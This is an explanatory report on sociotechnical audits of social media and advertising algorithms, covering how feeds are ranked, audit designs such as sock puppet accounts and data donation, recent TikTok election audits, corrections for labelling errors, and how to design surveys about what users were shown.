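# Sociotechnical audits of personalised algorithms: combining system testing with user surveys and interventions

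## What a sociotechnical audit is

A sociotechnical audit studies both a personalisation system and the people who use it. A personalisation system is software that selects or orders content separately for each user, and the usual subjects are social media feeds and online advertising. The audit measures what the system shows to different people, and also varies what people see to measure how they respond. The name dates from *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023), by Lam, Pandit and colleagues, who tested the method by swapping the advertisements that pairs of volunteers saw in their browsers.

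A company that runs a feed keeps logs of engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. These logs are incomplete evidence of whether the feed gives people what they want, because someone can spend two minutes on a post that infuriates them and later wish it had never appeared. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites randomised experiments at Twitter (now X) in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a plain feed of the newest posts. The extra time suggests that people want the ranked feed, and a preference inferred from behaviour in this way is called a revealed preference. The logs don't contain stated preferences, which are those people report when asked.

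Asking people how they like their feed has other problems. They answer from memory about posts they mostly skimmed, and they don't know what the software left out. If they complain about too much politics, the cause might be the ranking, the accounts they chose to follow, or that week's news.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranked feed would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking had picked. To find this, the researchers had to know both which set each tweet came from and what the participant thought of it. Logs of viewing time would not have been enough because they don't record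 opinions, nor would a general satisfaction survey, which doesn't ask about particular tweets.

### How a personalisation system works

Platforms differ in detail, but their recommendation systems are more alike than different, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. X is a convenient example because it has published the code behind its main feed (X, 2026).

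The system starts with an inventory, the pool of content it could show a given user. On X, this combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts.

A model then predicts engagement by estimating, for each remaining post, the probability that the user will like it, reply, repost, click, linger, mute the author or report the post. Most platforms base these estimates on how similar users have responded to similar posts.

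Next comes the ranking. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X released the working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. A commentator's reading of the code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, gives a like a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report minus 234. Suppose the model puts the chance that you will like post A at 20% and the chance that you will reply at 1%. Post A scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. For post B the chances are 5% and 4%, so it scores 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225 and ranks higher, although you are four times less likely to like it. If the model also sees one chance in a thousand that you will report post B, the score drops by 0.234 and the post sinks to the bottom. (The real score has dozens more terms, and several adjustments follow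 it.)

The system shows the top of the ranked list. A user's exposure is whatever then appears on their screen, whether or not they pay attention to it. Exposure is usually much smaller than the list. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Finally, the system adds the user's response to the record that the model uses for its next predictions, and the cycle starts again.

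In the Knight First Amendment Institute's account, companies that care about revenue and about people coming back next month still predict engagement because nobody has a good way to connect those goals to the choice of a single post at a single moment, whereas every post yields engagement data at once. Companies know that engagement is a proxy. According to testimony published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2021), established platforms use many signals and typically do not aim simply to maximise short-run engagement.

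The last step of the cycle is the reason for studying software and users together, because the feed affects what users do, which in turn affects their next feed. People have argued for years over whether YouTube's algorithm pushes viewers towards extreme videos or viewers find them on their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay treats this as a false choice, since the algorithm and viewers can produce that outcome by influencing each other.

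### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The word "audit" came to this field from research on discrimination rather than from accountancy. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations in their own communities. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large field tests in which people went looking for homes so that researchers could measure how much race affected their treatment. Later researchers used written applications. In one well-known study, they answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four fictitious résumés each, varied the signals of race, and recorded which applicants the employers called back. Both kinds of test change one thing about the applicant, keep the rest as constant as possible, and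 compare the treatment.

In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this logic to internet platforms. They noted that a housing test estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, and no single landlord mattered much, whereas an algorithm audit nearly always targets one company, which can resist. They described five designs for such audits.

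In a code audit, researchers obtain the software and inspect it. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that companies would hand over their code, and that reading it would reveal much, because the behaviour of such a system depends on the data it receives. The second doubt still applies to X, which has since published its code. Anyone can look up how much weight X gives a reply, but the weights alone aren't enough to work out which posts a particular person will see.

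A noninvasive user audit gathers what ordinary users already encounter, through questionnaires or, better, through screenshots and browser add-ons. Because the researchers manipulate nothing, they will struggle to explain why one group gets worse results than another. Questionnaire answers can also be wrong because people misremember or answer tactfully. Sandvig and colleagues cite survey research in which self-reports of behaviour had error rates as high as 50% when checked against measurements. A scraping audit sends repeated automated queries to a platform and records the results. It works for public pages but, like the user audit, lacks random assignment.

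Sock puppet audits are the most similar to the résumé studies. Researchers write programs that imitate users, with two accounts that behave identically but differ in one trait. A 2015 tool called AdFisher worked this way, and its makers found that Google showed more advertisements for high-paying jobs to accounts registered as male. The method involves deception, since the researchers feed false data into a live system. A crowdsourced audit uses hired people instead of programs. Sandvig and colleagues thought it the most promising of the five, partly because American computer-misuse law restricts paid people less than scripts.

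Audits also happen without any researcher in charge. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users posted test pictures, compared the results and discovered that the site's image-cropping software favoured white faces over Black ones, even though the company had tested it for bias before launch.

Researchers use all of these designs to study the system, and they mostly stop at its output, much as the résumé studies mostly stopped at the callback. Vecchione and colleagues point to a review of more than 100 audit studies of hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, even though a good deal of further discrimination happened after the callback. Similarly, an audit of a feed that ends with a list of posts doesn't show whether people read the posts, ignore them, get angry or change their habits.

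Other researchers studied those reactions, but usually in separate papers. Bandy (2021) reviewed the field in *Problematic Machine Behavior* and counted 62 studies as algorithm audits. Bandy excluded nine others because they examined how people experienced or perceived a system without testing the system itself.

### The definition, and what falls short of it

Lam and colleagues define a sociotechnical audit as a combination of an algorithm audit and a user audit. In an algorithm audit, researchers change the inputs to a system, for example by testing it with a range of users or behaviours, and observe the outputs to infer properties of the system. In a user audit, they change the inputs to the user, for example by showing different system outputs, and observe the effects to draw conclusions about users. A study can therefore involve users without being a sociotechnical audit. Sandvig's "noninvasive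 user audit", for example, is a way of learning about the platform and may contain no user audit in Lam's terms.

The definition allows the system's inputs to vary without researchers controlling them. If researchers collect the feeds of several hundred real people, those people count as the varied input, even though nobody assigned them their histories or tastes. This method is much weaker than a pair of sock puppets for working out which trait the software responds to, but it describes feeds that real people get.

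Lam and colleagues sort the existing methods like this:

| Method | Algorithm audit | User audit | Sociotechnical audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced audit | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Other algorithm audit designs | Yes | No | No |
| Descriptive methods, such as surveys and interviews | No | Possibly | No |
| Randomised controlled trial | No | Yes | No |
| Field experiment | No | Yes | No |
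| Design intervention | No | Yes | No |
| A/B test | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |

Crowdsourced audits involve real people but tend to cover only the system half of a sociotechnical audit, because outside researchers usually cannot change what the platform shows those people. For example, volunteers used Mozilla's RegretsReporter to report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. These reports provide information about the recommendations and the volunteers' opinions of them, but they cannot show how the same volunteers would have reacted to different recommendations.

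Randomised trials have the opposite gap. Lam and colleagues describe one in which researchers showed crowdworkers differently worded notices that a social media post was a paid promotion. Such a trial can establish which wording people understand, but not how often any platform shows paid promotions or to whom.

An A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, could in principle cover both the system and its users, since the company controls the system and can watch how users respond. But companies normally use these tests to pick the version that does better on a measure they have already chosen, such as time spent. A company can learn how users respond to the winning version without looking at which posts it promoted. A company testing its own product also isn't an independent outsider, and Lam and colleagues think such outsiders are best placed to run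 audits because audits exist to hold someone accountable.

Some studies met the definition of a sociotechnical audit before the term existed. In one, researchers found gender and racial bias in search results, then ran controlled experiments that showed people different results.

Lam and colleagues say a survey "possibly" counts, depending on whether the researchers vary anything. Suppose they record a thousand people's feeds for a month and ask each person once how hostile they feel towards the other political party. People with angrier feeds may well report more hostility, but that may be because angrier people follow angrier accounts. The researchers didn't change what anyone saw, so the survey is descriptive and the study meets the strict definition only in part. The questionnaire in Milli and colleagues' study did vary the input to the user, because each participant read tweets from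 two sources and the researchers could compare the reactions. The variation was mild, since participants read the tweets in a survey form and their own feeds stayed the same.

Many useful studies combine a system measurement with a purely descriptive survey, so the rest of this report uses the term for this looser form as well as the strict one. The difference matters whenever a study makes a claim about cause.

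### Comparing one feed with another

To say that a system promotes something, researchers need to compare its feed with a baseline feed, usually the newest posts from followed accounts in time order. Amplification is how much more prominent some content is under the system's ranking than in the baseline feed or the inventory.

The choice of comparison can reverse the answer. Suppose 30% of the posts in a ranked feed are political, against 20% in the same user's time-ordered feed and 40% in the whole inventory. The ranking amplifies politics by half relative to the time-ordered feed, but reduces it by a quarter relative to the inventory. The MIT Initiative asked in its testimony whether anyone can specify what an algorithm "amplifies" simply enough to assign moral or legal responsibility, and this dependence on the comparison is one reason to doubt it.

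Researchers often report such differences in standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation measures how widely values typically spread around their average, and dividing by it puts results from different scales into a common unit. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in the ranked feed were 0.24 SD more partisan than those in the time-ordered feed and expressed 0.47 SD more anger. If the values followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the ranked feed would be more partisan than about 59% of tweets in the time-ordered feed and angrier than about 68% of them. The ranked feed is noticeably angrier on average, but the two feeds still overlap a great deal.

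Political studies also measure affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Someone who rates their own side at 80 out of 100 and the other side at 30 has a gap of 50. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, participants in Milli and colleagues' study felt 0.17 SD worse about the other side and 0.08 SD better about their own. Both changes widen the gap, but participants reported these feelings straight after reading individual tweets, and the feelings may fade by the next day.

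## Measuring what the system shows people

Milli and colleagues had a convenient baseline. Twitter offered a time-ordered feed beside the ranked one, so they could collect both from the same account. Most audits aim at a similar comparison under worse conditions. Their estimand, meaning the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, is the difference between what the system showed a user and what a baseline would have shown the same user at the same time. For political posts it is

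difference = political share of the system's feed − political share of the baseline feed

averaged over a stated group of users and a stated period. Both terms take the user's history as it stands. Someone who had spent the past year on a time-ordered feed would probably follow different accounts by now, and a comparison of today's two feeds leaves that out.

### Three ways to collect a feed

Researchers who want the most control use sock puppet accounts. They choose each account's age, location and interests, and they script what it searches for, which videos it watches and for how long. Their software logs every item the platform shows the account, along with the item's author, its description and the time it appeared.

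The weakness of automated accounts is that they are unrealistic, since they are usually a few days old, have no friends and behave as consistently as a script. The script can also send the wrong signals. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) re-ran several earlier audits and criticised set-ups in which accounts watched videos on their supposed interest for less time than other videos, which would signal the opposite of what the researchers intended. Platforms also try to detect and remove bots. TikTok banned five of the team's accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more after it, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team stopped trying to test there.

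A browser extension on a volunteer's computer records a feed shaped by years of real use. It can log which posts reached the screen, and it can sometimes fetch a baseline feed from the same account, as Milli and colleagues' extension did. Researchers control much less with this method, but they can standardise the task. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, had 300 crowdworkers with active Google or Bing accounts run the same list of searches, so the queries stayed fixed while personal histories varied. An extension misses whatever people do in phone apps, and people who agree to install one may not resemble those who refuse. It also depends on the page's layout. TikTok's page code differed between countries and changed a few times during Mosnar's study, which broke the study's bots and would break an extension as easily.

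The third method is data donation. European data protection law (the GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can pass that copy to researchers. A donated TikTok file covers viewing on the phone and goes back to before the study began, so it includes viewing that the study couldn't have influenced. Researchers can choose only whom to ask, and they get only the fields the company includes. The file lists what the person watched but has no baseline to compare it with.

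Donated data can also be incomplete. Mosnar and colleagues requested the files for their own bots, whose actions they already knew. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Ordinary accounts that people used only through TikTok's website had the same gap, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. A donated file without likes may therefore come from someone who liked many videos on the website. TikTok's ranking may also ignore likes made on the website, which would be a problem for any sock puppet audit that relies on them.

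### Choosing the baseline

A time-ordered feed is a good baseline on a platform where people mostly read accounts they follow. It shows what the ranking adds to, or takes away from, the user's own choices. It is much less useful on TikTok, because the main feed, For You, consists mostly of recommendations, and a new sock puppet that follows nobody has no time-ordered feed.

Comparing what people see with the full inventory would show how the system selects content, but outsiders can rarely see that inventory. They sometimes use videos they have collected as a substitute, but these include only what the system had already chosen to show somebody.

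An audit can also use other users' feeds as the baseline. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, did this in its AI-Auditology project to test whether TikTok targets advertising at minors. KInIT's *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026) defines the "profiling effect" as the share of an account's advertisements that match its interests, minus the share on the same topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. If 40% of the advertisements shown to a teenager interested in fitness are about fitness, against 15% for teenagers interested in gaming or beauty, the profiling effect is 25 percentage points. The subtraction matters because fitness advertisements may be common in every teenager's feed.

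The same subtraction cancels out anything the system does to every user. In the earlier example, politics made up 30% of the feed, more than in a time-ordered feed but less than in the inventory. If a second user with no interest in politics also gets 30%, comparing the two users gives a third result, a difference of zero.

### Twin accounts and random variation

Two identical accounts rarely get identical results. Hannák and colleagues listed the reasons this happens on search engines: the index changes constantly, data centres hold slightly different versions of it, and companies run A/B tests on some users. One search can also affect the next. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google included results about the chain's shops in Hawaii.

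Their remedy was to give one account a twin with the same settings and the same behaviour. Any difference between the twins is noise, and only a difference larger than that counts as personalisation:

personalisation = difference between treated and control accounts − difference between twins

With noise accounted for, 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results differed because of who was searching. Hannák and colleagues then created accounts to test which user traits mattered. Only login status and the location of the user's IP address produced differences above the noise. Search and browsing history did not, but an auditor without twin accounts could easily have attributed differences to them, since accounts with different histories do get different results.

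Short-video feeds are much noisier than search results. In early 2025, Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of TikTok accounts that did exactly the same things at the same time, and measured how far the hashtags on their videos overlapped. The average similarity was 10%. Across all their identically scripted control accounts it was 11%, but some pairs scored 2% and others 28%. If an auditor had compared an account that liked cat videos with one that didn't and found their feeds 5% similar, that would not have shown that the likes had any effect, because some identically scripted pairs were even less similar.

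How much location appears to change a feed also depends on how similarity is measured. When Mosnar and colleagues compared accounts by the proportion of hashtags they shared, similarity between accounts in different countries was about a tenth of that between American accounts. They then counted two videos as similar if they had any hashtag in common, even as part of a longer word. By this measure, American accounts were 80 to 90% similar to each other, and accounts in different countries were about 65% similar.

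### TikTok during the 2024 election

The largest recent audit of this kind is reported in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The researchers set up 21 phones with new accounts every week for 27 weeks, starting on 30 April 2024. They gave every account a stated age of 22 to 24, and faked the phones' GPS position and internet address to place them in New York, Texas or Georgia. In each state, three phones got Democratic training and three got Republican training. Three more phones in Georgia got none.

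During a day of training, each partisan phone played up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from eight channels that supported its party. The researchers had matched the two parties' channels on followers and likes. After a pause, the phone opened the For You feed and played every video for up to ten seconds, at ten videos an hour, for the rest of the week. The researchers then wiped the phones and repeated the process.

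After training, all the accounts behaved alike. This design isolates how TikTok responds to the initial signal, because nothing the accounts did later could widen the gap between them. Real partisans, however, would linger on some videos and skip others. Political content rose sharply after training and then declined over the week.

The researchers kept 323 of 567 runs. TikTok suspended some accounts, and the Texas phones lost their connection for part of the summer when nobody was there to fix them. The researchers kept only pairs of opposing accounts in which both had watched at least 150 recommended videos. They had planned to require 500, but lowered the minimum after learning how few videos the phones could get through. The remaining data contained about 284,000 recommendations of 176,000 different videos. Three language models classified the 40,264 videos that had English transcripts,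 less than a quarter of the total, as supporting or attacking either party or as neutral.

Each account then got a score equal to the Republican-leaning share of its political videos minus the Democratic-leaning share. In an invented example, a Republican-trained account whose political videos are 60% Republican-leaning and 10% Democratic-leaning scores +0.5. A Democratic-trained account whose political videos are 48% Democratic-leaning and 18% Republican-leaning scores −0.3. The Republican-trained account is 0.2 further from zero because its share of videos from its own side is 12 percentage points higher and its share from the other side is 8 points lower.

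The real results were close to this. Republican-trained accounts received 11.5% more content that agreed with their side than Democratic-trained accounts did (the article also gives the figure as 11.8%), while Democratic-trained accounts received 7.5% more content from the opposing side. These figures appear to be percentage points, since they add up to roughly the total skew of about 0.2 that Ibrahim and colleagues report.

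Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of what Democratic accounts saw and 5.8% of what Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both groups, at 2.9% for Democratic accounts and 2.3% for Republican ones.

This audit's baseline is another user's feed, so the result could arise without any political preference in TikTok's ranking if Republican videos were simply more popular. To test this, the researchers simulated feeds by drawing at random from the videos their phones had been shown up to that week, giving more weight to videos with more likes, views or comments, or from accounts with more followers. They tried 39 versions (48 by another count in the article). In every version the simulated skew was well below the real one, and many versions leaned Democratic. This is good evidence against popularity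 as the explanation, at least as measured by public numbers. But TikTok also records how long people watch each video, which outsiders can't see, and the simulation drew only on videos that TikTok had already recommended.

A difference in the training videos may be the more serious limit. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. If TikTok groups users by the kind of creator they watch, it may have treated the phones trained on Democratic channels as belonging to followers of officials, and the others as belonging to fans of political influencers. Some of the skew would then reflect the type of creator rather than the party. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and don't claim to know what caused the skew. Their results also cover only an account's first week, and only English-language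 videos with usable speech.

### Accounts that choose what to watch

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), a second TikTok audit from AI-Auditology, ran 68 automated accounts through American internet addresses in September 2025 and January 2026. Speech-recognition software transcribed each video as it appeared, and a language model, GPT-4.1, classified its topic and stance. If the video matched the account's assigned interests, the account played it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, it skipped the video after a second or two. The software had to be fast because spending several seconds on a 15-second video would itself have signalled interest.

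The topics were the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. In the first experiment, 32 accounts watched 25 cooking videos and then 25 on a polarising topic before opening the For You feed. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, and nearly all of those were about cooking. Watching another 25 polarising videos three days later barely changed this.

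In the second experiment, 32 new accounts started with the polarising topic alone, although they still watched any cooking videos that turned up. Over 15 days the eight accounts for each topic received these totals:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually took over the feeds for the first three topics. Cooking did not displace political videos, and made up about a quarter of the politics feed. Pecher and colleagues interpret this as TikTok neutralising topics prone to misinformation. They point out that vaccine and politics hashtags are similarly popular, so supply alone should not explain the difference. This comparison is suggestive, but hashtag totals don't show how many new videos TikTok could recommend that month.

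The results on political stance differ from those of the election audit. Accounts trained on one side of US politics mostly got videos from that side, and Pecher and colleagues found no significant difference between left and right. Four other accounts watched both sides equally, but their feeds leaned left, scoring about −0.7 at the start and about −0.8 at the end on a scale where −1 means entirely left-leaning. If the scale is linear, about 85% of the political videos were left-leaning at the start and about 90% at the end.

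Both audits could be right, because they were done under different conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues studied an election campaign using phones that played every video. Pecher and colleagues studied TikTok's website about a year later, during a Republican presidency, using accounts set up to engage with content that matched their assigned views. There may have been more criticism of the government then, and Pecher and colleagues say that current events may explain the lean they found. They also used only four accounts, which is very few given how much results can differ between identical accounts. Because those accounts used the website, their likes and bookmarks may have had little effect, in which case the recommendations depended mostly on viewing time.

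### When the labels are wrong

Both audits rely on software to label videos, and some labels are wrong. Two numbers describe the errors. Sensitivity is the share of political videos that the software correctly labels as political. Specificity is the share of non-political videos that it correctly labels as non-political. If auditors know both, they can correct the observed share:

true prevalence = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

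Suppose sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.95, and the software labels 14% of a feed as political. The true share is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 12%. In a feed of 1,000 videos, this means 120 are political. The software correctly labels 96 of them and wrongly labels 44 of the other 880, for a total of 140, or 14%.

Errors of this kind also shrink the measured differences between feeds. If a second feed is really 20% political, the software labels 20% of it political, because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out. The true gap between the feeds is 8 points, but the measured gap is 6. In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the formula's denominator, here 0.75, provided the error rates are the same in both feeds. If the rates differ, the errors can create a gap where none exists.

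A single accuracy figure isn't enough for this correction. In a feed where 5% of videos are political, software that labels nothing as political is 95% accurate, even though it misses every political video. The error rates also depend on the videos used to measure them. Pecher and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos found by searching, and it identified climate videos with 98% accuracy. All its errors on topic were false alarms. But the climate accounts must have scrolled through thousands of videos, and the model labelled only six as about climate change, so false alarms were clearly much rarer in real feeds than in the test.

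In KInIT's advertising audit, the feeds of accounts interested in politics were full of AI-generated satire and Pakistani political news. The software labelled these videos poorly and human annotators struggled too, so the researchers dropped politics from the analysis. For the remaining topics, they checked 113 videos by hand and found that the software had identified the type of advertisement correctly in about 90% of them.

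Labelling people causes similar problems. To test whether a platform's software steers advertisements by race, auditors buy two advertisements at the same time for the same audience and compare who receives each. This controls for who is online and what other advertisers are bidding. But platforms don't report recipients' race, and only a few American states list it in public voter files. Elsewhere auditors have to infer it, often from surname and address.

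In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann calculated how misclassifying people's race affects an audit's result. They simulated an audience of 30,000 people, half Black and half white, and a platform delivering two advertisements. The platform delivered the first to 13% fewer Black people and 13% more white people than it should have, and delivered the second evenly. The researchers took their error rates from North Carolina voter records, where 47% of the people the method classified as Black were white, and 14% of those it classified as white were Black.

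| | True race known | Race inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of recipients, first advertisement | 43% | 48% |
| Black share of recipients, second advertisement | 50% | 50% |
| Measured skew | 7 points | 2 points |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.07 | 1.39 |

The skew still exists, but the auditor would report no significant evidence of it. About half of the people the auditor classified as Black aren't Black, and the platform shows them the first advertisement more often, which offsets the shortfall among those who are. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, errors in inferring race always move the measured skew towards zero and never create a skew where none exists. The main assumption is that the platform's software responds to people's actual race, or to close proxies for it, rather than to the surnames and addresses the auditor used to infer it.

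They also offer a correction, which uses known error rates to estimate how many recipients of each advertisement were really Black or white. In their simulations, it detected skews that the uncorrected test had missed. Their numbers are for race, but the method should also work for gender or age if auditors first measure the error rates for those traits.

### How long a result lasts

Hannák and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for long, because search engines keep changing. Mosnar and colleagues tested whether findings about TikTok still held by repeating earlier audits, the first of which was more than three years old. The earlier researchers had found that following an account personalised the feed most, but in 2025 watching a video had the strongest effect. Feeds also differed more between accounts that behaved identically. They were 35% similar in the older audit by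 Boeker and Urman, compared with 10% in the new one.

Not all of this reflects a change in the ranking. Follows made on the website may not have registered, and the available videos had changed completely. One earlier script had its accounts look for a sports event that was long over. To separate changes in ranking from changes in content, auditors would need the original list of recommended videos, but earlier teams had often not published theirs. Getting the audits to run again took about nine person-months, partly because the published code was incomplete or missing.

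A platform can change its ranking overnight. X, for example, would only have to edit the weights in its score. An audit result therefore needs a date, because it is evidence only about the system as it was at that time. Repeating audits regularly would help, but platforms can prevent it. Ibrahim and colleagues had to stop their audit of TikTok on 11 November 2024, just after the election, when the platform stepped up its detection of bots. They could not find out whether the skew outlasted the campaign.

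### What a record of outputs leaves out

Even a perfect record of a feed doesn't measure how much attention people pay to each video. The phones in the election audit spent ten seconds on every recommended video, but people spend longer on some than on others. Zannettou and colleagues, whose study Mosnar and colleagues discuss, found in donated viewing histories that TikTok users leave most videos before the end. A Democrat may therefore see only the first few seconds of some anti-Democratic videos in their feed.

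The record also omits how viewers responded to a video. A clip that the software labels as an attack on Democrats might persuade one Democrat, amuse another and prompt a third to donate to the party. Ibrahim and colleagues state that they measured which content accounts received, not its effect on attitudes or behaviour.

The researchers surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users about how their feeds had changed over the previous year. Republicans were more likely to report an increase in Republican content than Democrats were to report an increase in Democratic content, which fits the audit's findings. But the researchers had no record of the respondents' feeds, so they could not check whether the reported changes had happened.

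## Surveying people about what they were shown

In their survey of TikTok users, Ibrahim and colleagues could not separate a change in people's feeds from a change in what people noticed. Researchers who have recorded a person's feed can separate the two. They can ask about particular posts and skip any question that the log answers better. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) used log data for TikTok users' behaviour and relied on the users' own answers only for their feelings about TikTok.

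### What each kind of survey can answer

In an item-level survey, people answer questions about particular posts or advertisements the system showed them, as in Milli and colleagues' tweet-by-tweet survey. Researchers can use the answers to learn what a person thinks of a given post and to compare rankings.

An overall rating, such as "How satisfied are you with your feed?", covers properties of the feed that no single post has, like repetition or the number of advertisements. Someone could enjoy each of forty cat videos and still be dissatisfied with a feed that contains nothing else. But researchers can't trace a low rating back to the posts that caused it.

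Short questions inside the feed, such as "Did you want to see this?", capture a reaction before the person forgets it. They are a form of experience sampling, in which researchers question people repeatedly during daily life, at set times or after a particular event. *The CAST-framework* (2026), a guide to measuring social media use, describes the method as rich in meaning but burdensome and reactive, meaning that people who expect a question may use the feed differently.

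Outside researchers usually can't insert questions into a platform's app, so they ask just after people have used it. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of sessions that people regret, participants got a phone notification after a social media session, answered questions on seven-point scales, and completed a longer survey at the end of the day. Prompts at random times can miss whatever happens between them. To avoid this, *Flow on Social Media?* (2026) had participants reconstruct the preceding hours three times a day for five days.

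To find out whether attitudes change, researchers use a panel, a group of people who answer the same questions at least twice. If the panel's members become more hostile to the other party between March and June, researchers can't attribute the change to the members' feeds unless they also varied those feeds.

A rating of one post can't replace such a panel. Suppose someone reads a post and reports feeling 2 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and their feed contains ten such posts a day. If the effects added up, the person would be 600 points colder after a month, which is impossible on that scale. Some of the effect must fade, or later posts must have less effect than earlier ones, or other posts must have the opposite effect. Researchers can't tell from the rating which of these happens, or how much of the 2 points is left a week later. The rating may not even reflect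 a change of opinion, since a post can infuriate a reader who already held that opinion. To show lasting change, researchers need to ask about the attitude itself, ask again after a delay, and include a comparison group with a different feed, because the news also changes attitudes.

### Building an item-level survey

The survey starts from a log that separates posts the system delivered to the device from posts that reached the screen. The researchers need a rule for what counts as seen, such as at least half of the post being visible for a second. To study people's experience, they should sample from the posts that meet the rule, but to judge the ranking they also need some of the delivered posts that the person never reached.

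Researchers need to oversample rare kinds of post and then correct for this in the analysis. Suppose a person saw 300 posts, 30 of them political, and the researchers ask about 10 political posts and 10 others. The person wants to see 3 of the political posts and 6 of the others, which is 45% of the posts in the survey. But each political post in the survey represents 3 posts in the feed, and each of the others represents 27, so the person wants an estimated (3 × 3 + 6 × 27) / 300 = 57% of the whole feed.

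Next, the researchers mix in decoys, posts that the person never saw. Good decoys resemble the real posts in date, topic and style, and other participants' feeds are a convenient source. Researchers who log only one device can't be sure that a decoy is new to the person, who may have seen it on another device. An invented post avoids this problem, but the researchers have to tell participants afterwards that it was fake.

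Each post should look as it did in the feed, but without labels such as "Suggested for you" that would reveal which ranking chose it. It is harder to decide whether to keep like counts and mentions of friends, because they affect how people respond to a post. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young adults curate a feed of real Facebook posts and added social tags like these to four posts chosen at random, partly to see whether people's choices changed.

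The software then shuffles all the posts separately for each participant. People answer questions about later posts less carefully, and random order spreads the less careful answers evenly across the rankings and the decoys. Nobody running the survey should know where a post came from while a participant is rating it.

The questions for a single post could be these:

| Question | Answers | Purpose |
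|---|---|---|
| Do you remember seeing this post yesterday? | Yes, no, not sure | Compare memory of real posts and decoys |
| How much do you want to see posts like this in your feed? | 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much) | Record a stated preference |
| Did it make you feel any of these? | Amused, angry, interested, worried, none | Record the immediate reaction |
| What is the post mainly about? | Four topics, one of them correct | Check that the person read it |

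The memory question comes first because reading a post closely makes it feel familiar. The list of feelings includes pleasant ones so that participants don't feel prompted to complain. Participants also answer all four questions about decoys, which keeps the decoys from standing out and lets the researchers check whether people want the posts the system chose for them more than posts it chose for somebody else.

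Some researchers use decoys to test attention. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, an experiment with a simulated platform, participants saw five posts at the end and had to identify each as old or new. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than two wrong. This is a lenient test, since a person who guesses every time has a 50% chance of passing. With ten posts and a pass mark of eight, a guesser would pass about 5% of the time.

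An audit of a real feed needs a different check, because a participant who fails to recognise yesterday's posts may have scrolled past them without looking. The auditor would want to know that, and excluding such people would make the feed seem more memorable than it was. The question about the post's topic avoids this problem because it tests only whether the person is paying attention to the survey.

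### Remembering things that never happened

After the 2016 US presidential election, the economists Allcott and Gentzkow asked people whether they remembered fake news headlines from the campaign. On average, about 15% recalled seeing each of 14 fake headlines that had circulated, and about 14% recalled seeing headlines the researchers had made up.

Without the invented headlines, the survey would have suggested that about 15% of Americans saw the typical fake story. The previous section's correction for mislabelled videos also works here, with the 14% as the false-alarm rate. If everyone who saw a headline remembered it, the true share who saw it is (0.15 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.14), or about 1%. If only half of them remembered it, the share is (0.15 − 0.14) / (0.5 − 0.14), or about 3%. Both figures assume that people falsely remember real headlines they never saw as often as they do invented ones,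 and much of the one-point gap could be due to chance.

The form of a memory question also affects how much people report seeing. In *See, Like, Share, Remember*, adolescents looked at mock Facebook feeds that contained 36 brands. When asked to list the brands from memory (recall), they correctly named 3.2 on average, or 9%. When they chose from a list of the 36 brands and 20 decoys (recognition), they correctly picked 15.8, or 44%, but also picked about 2.4 decoys, a false-alarm rate of about 12%.

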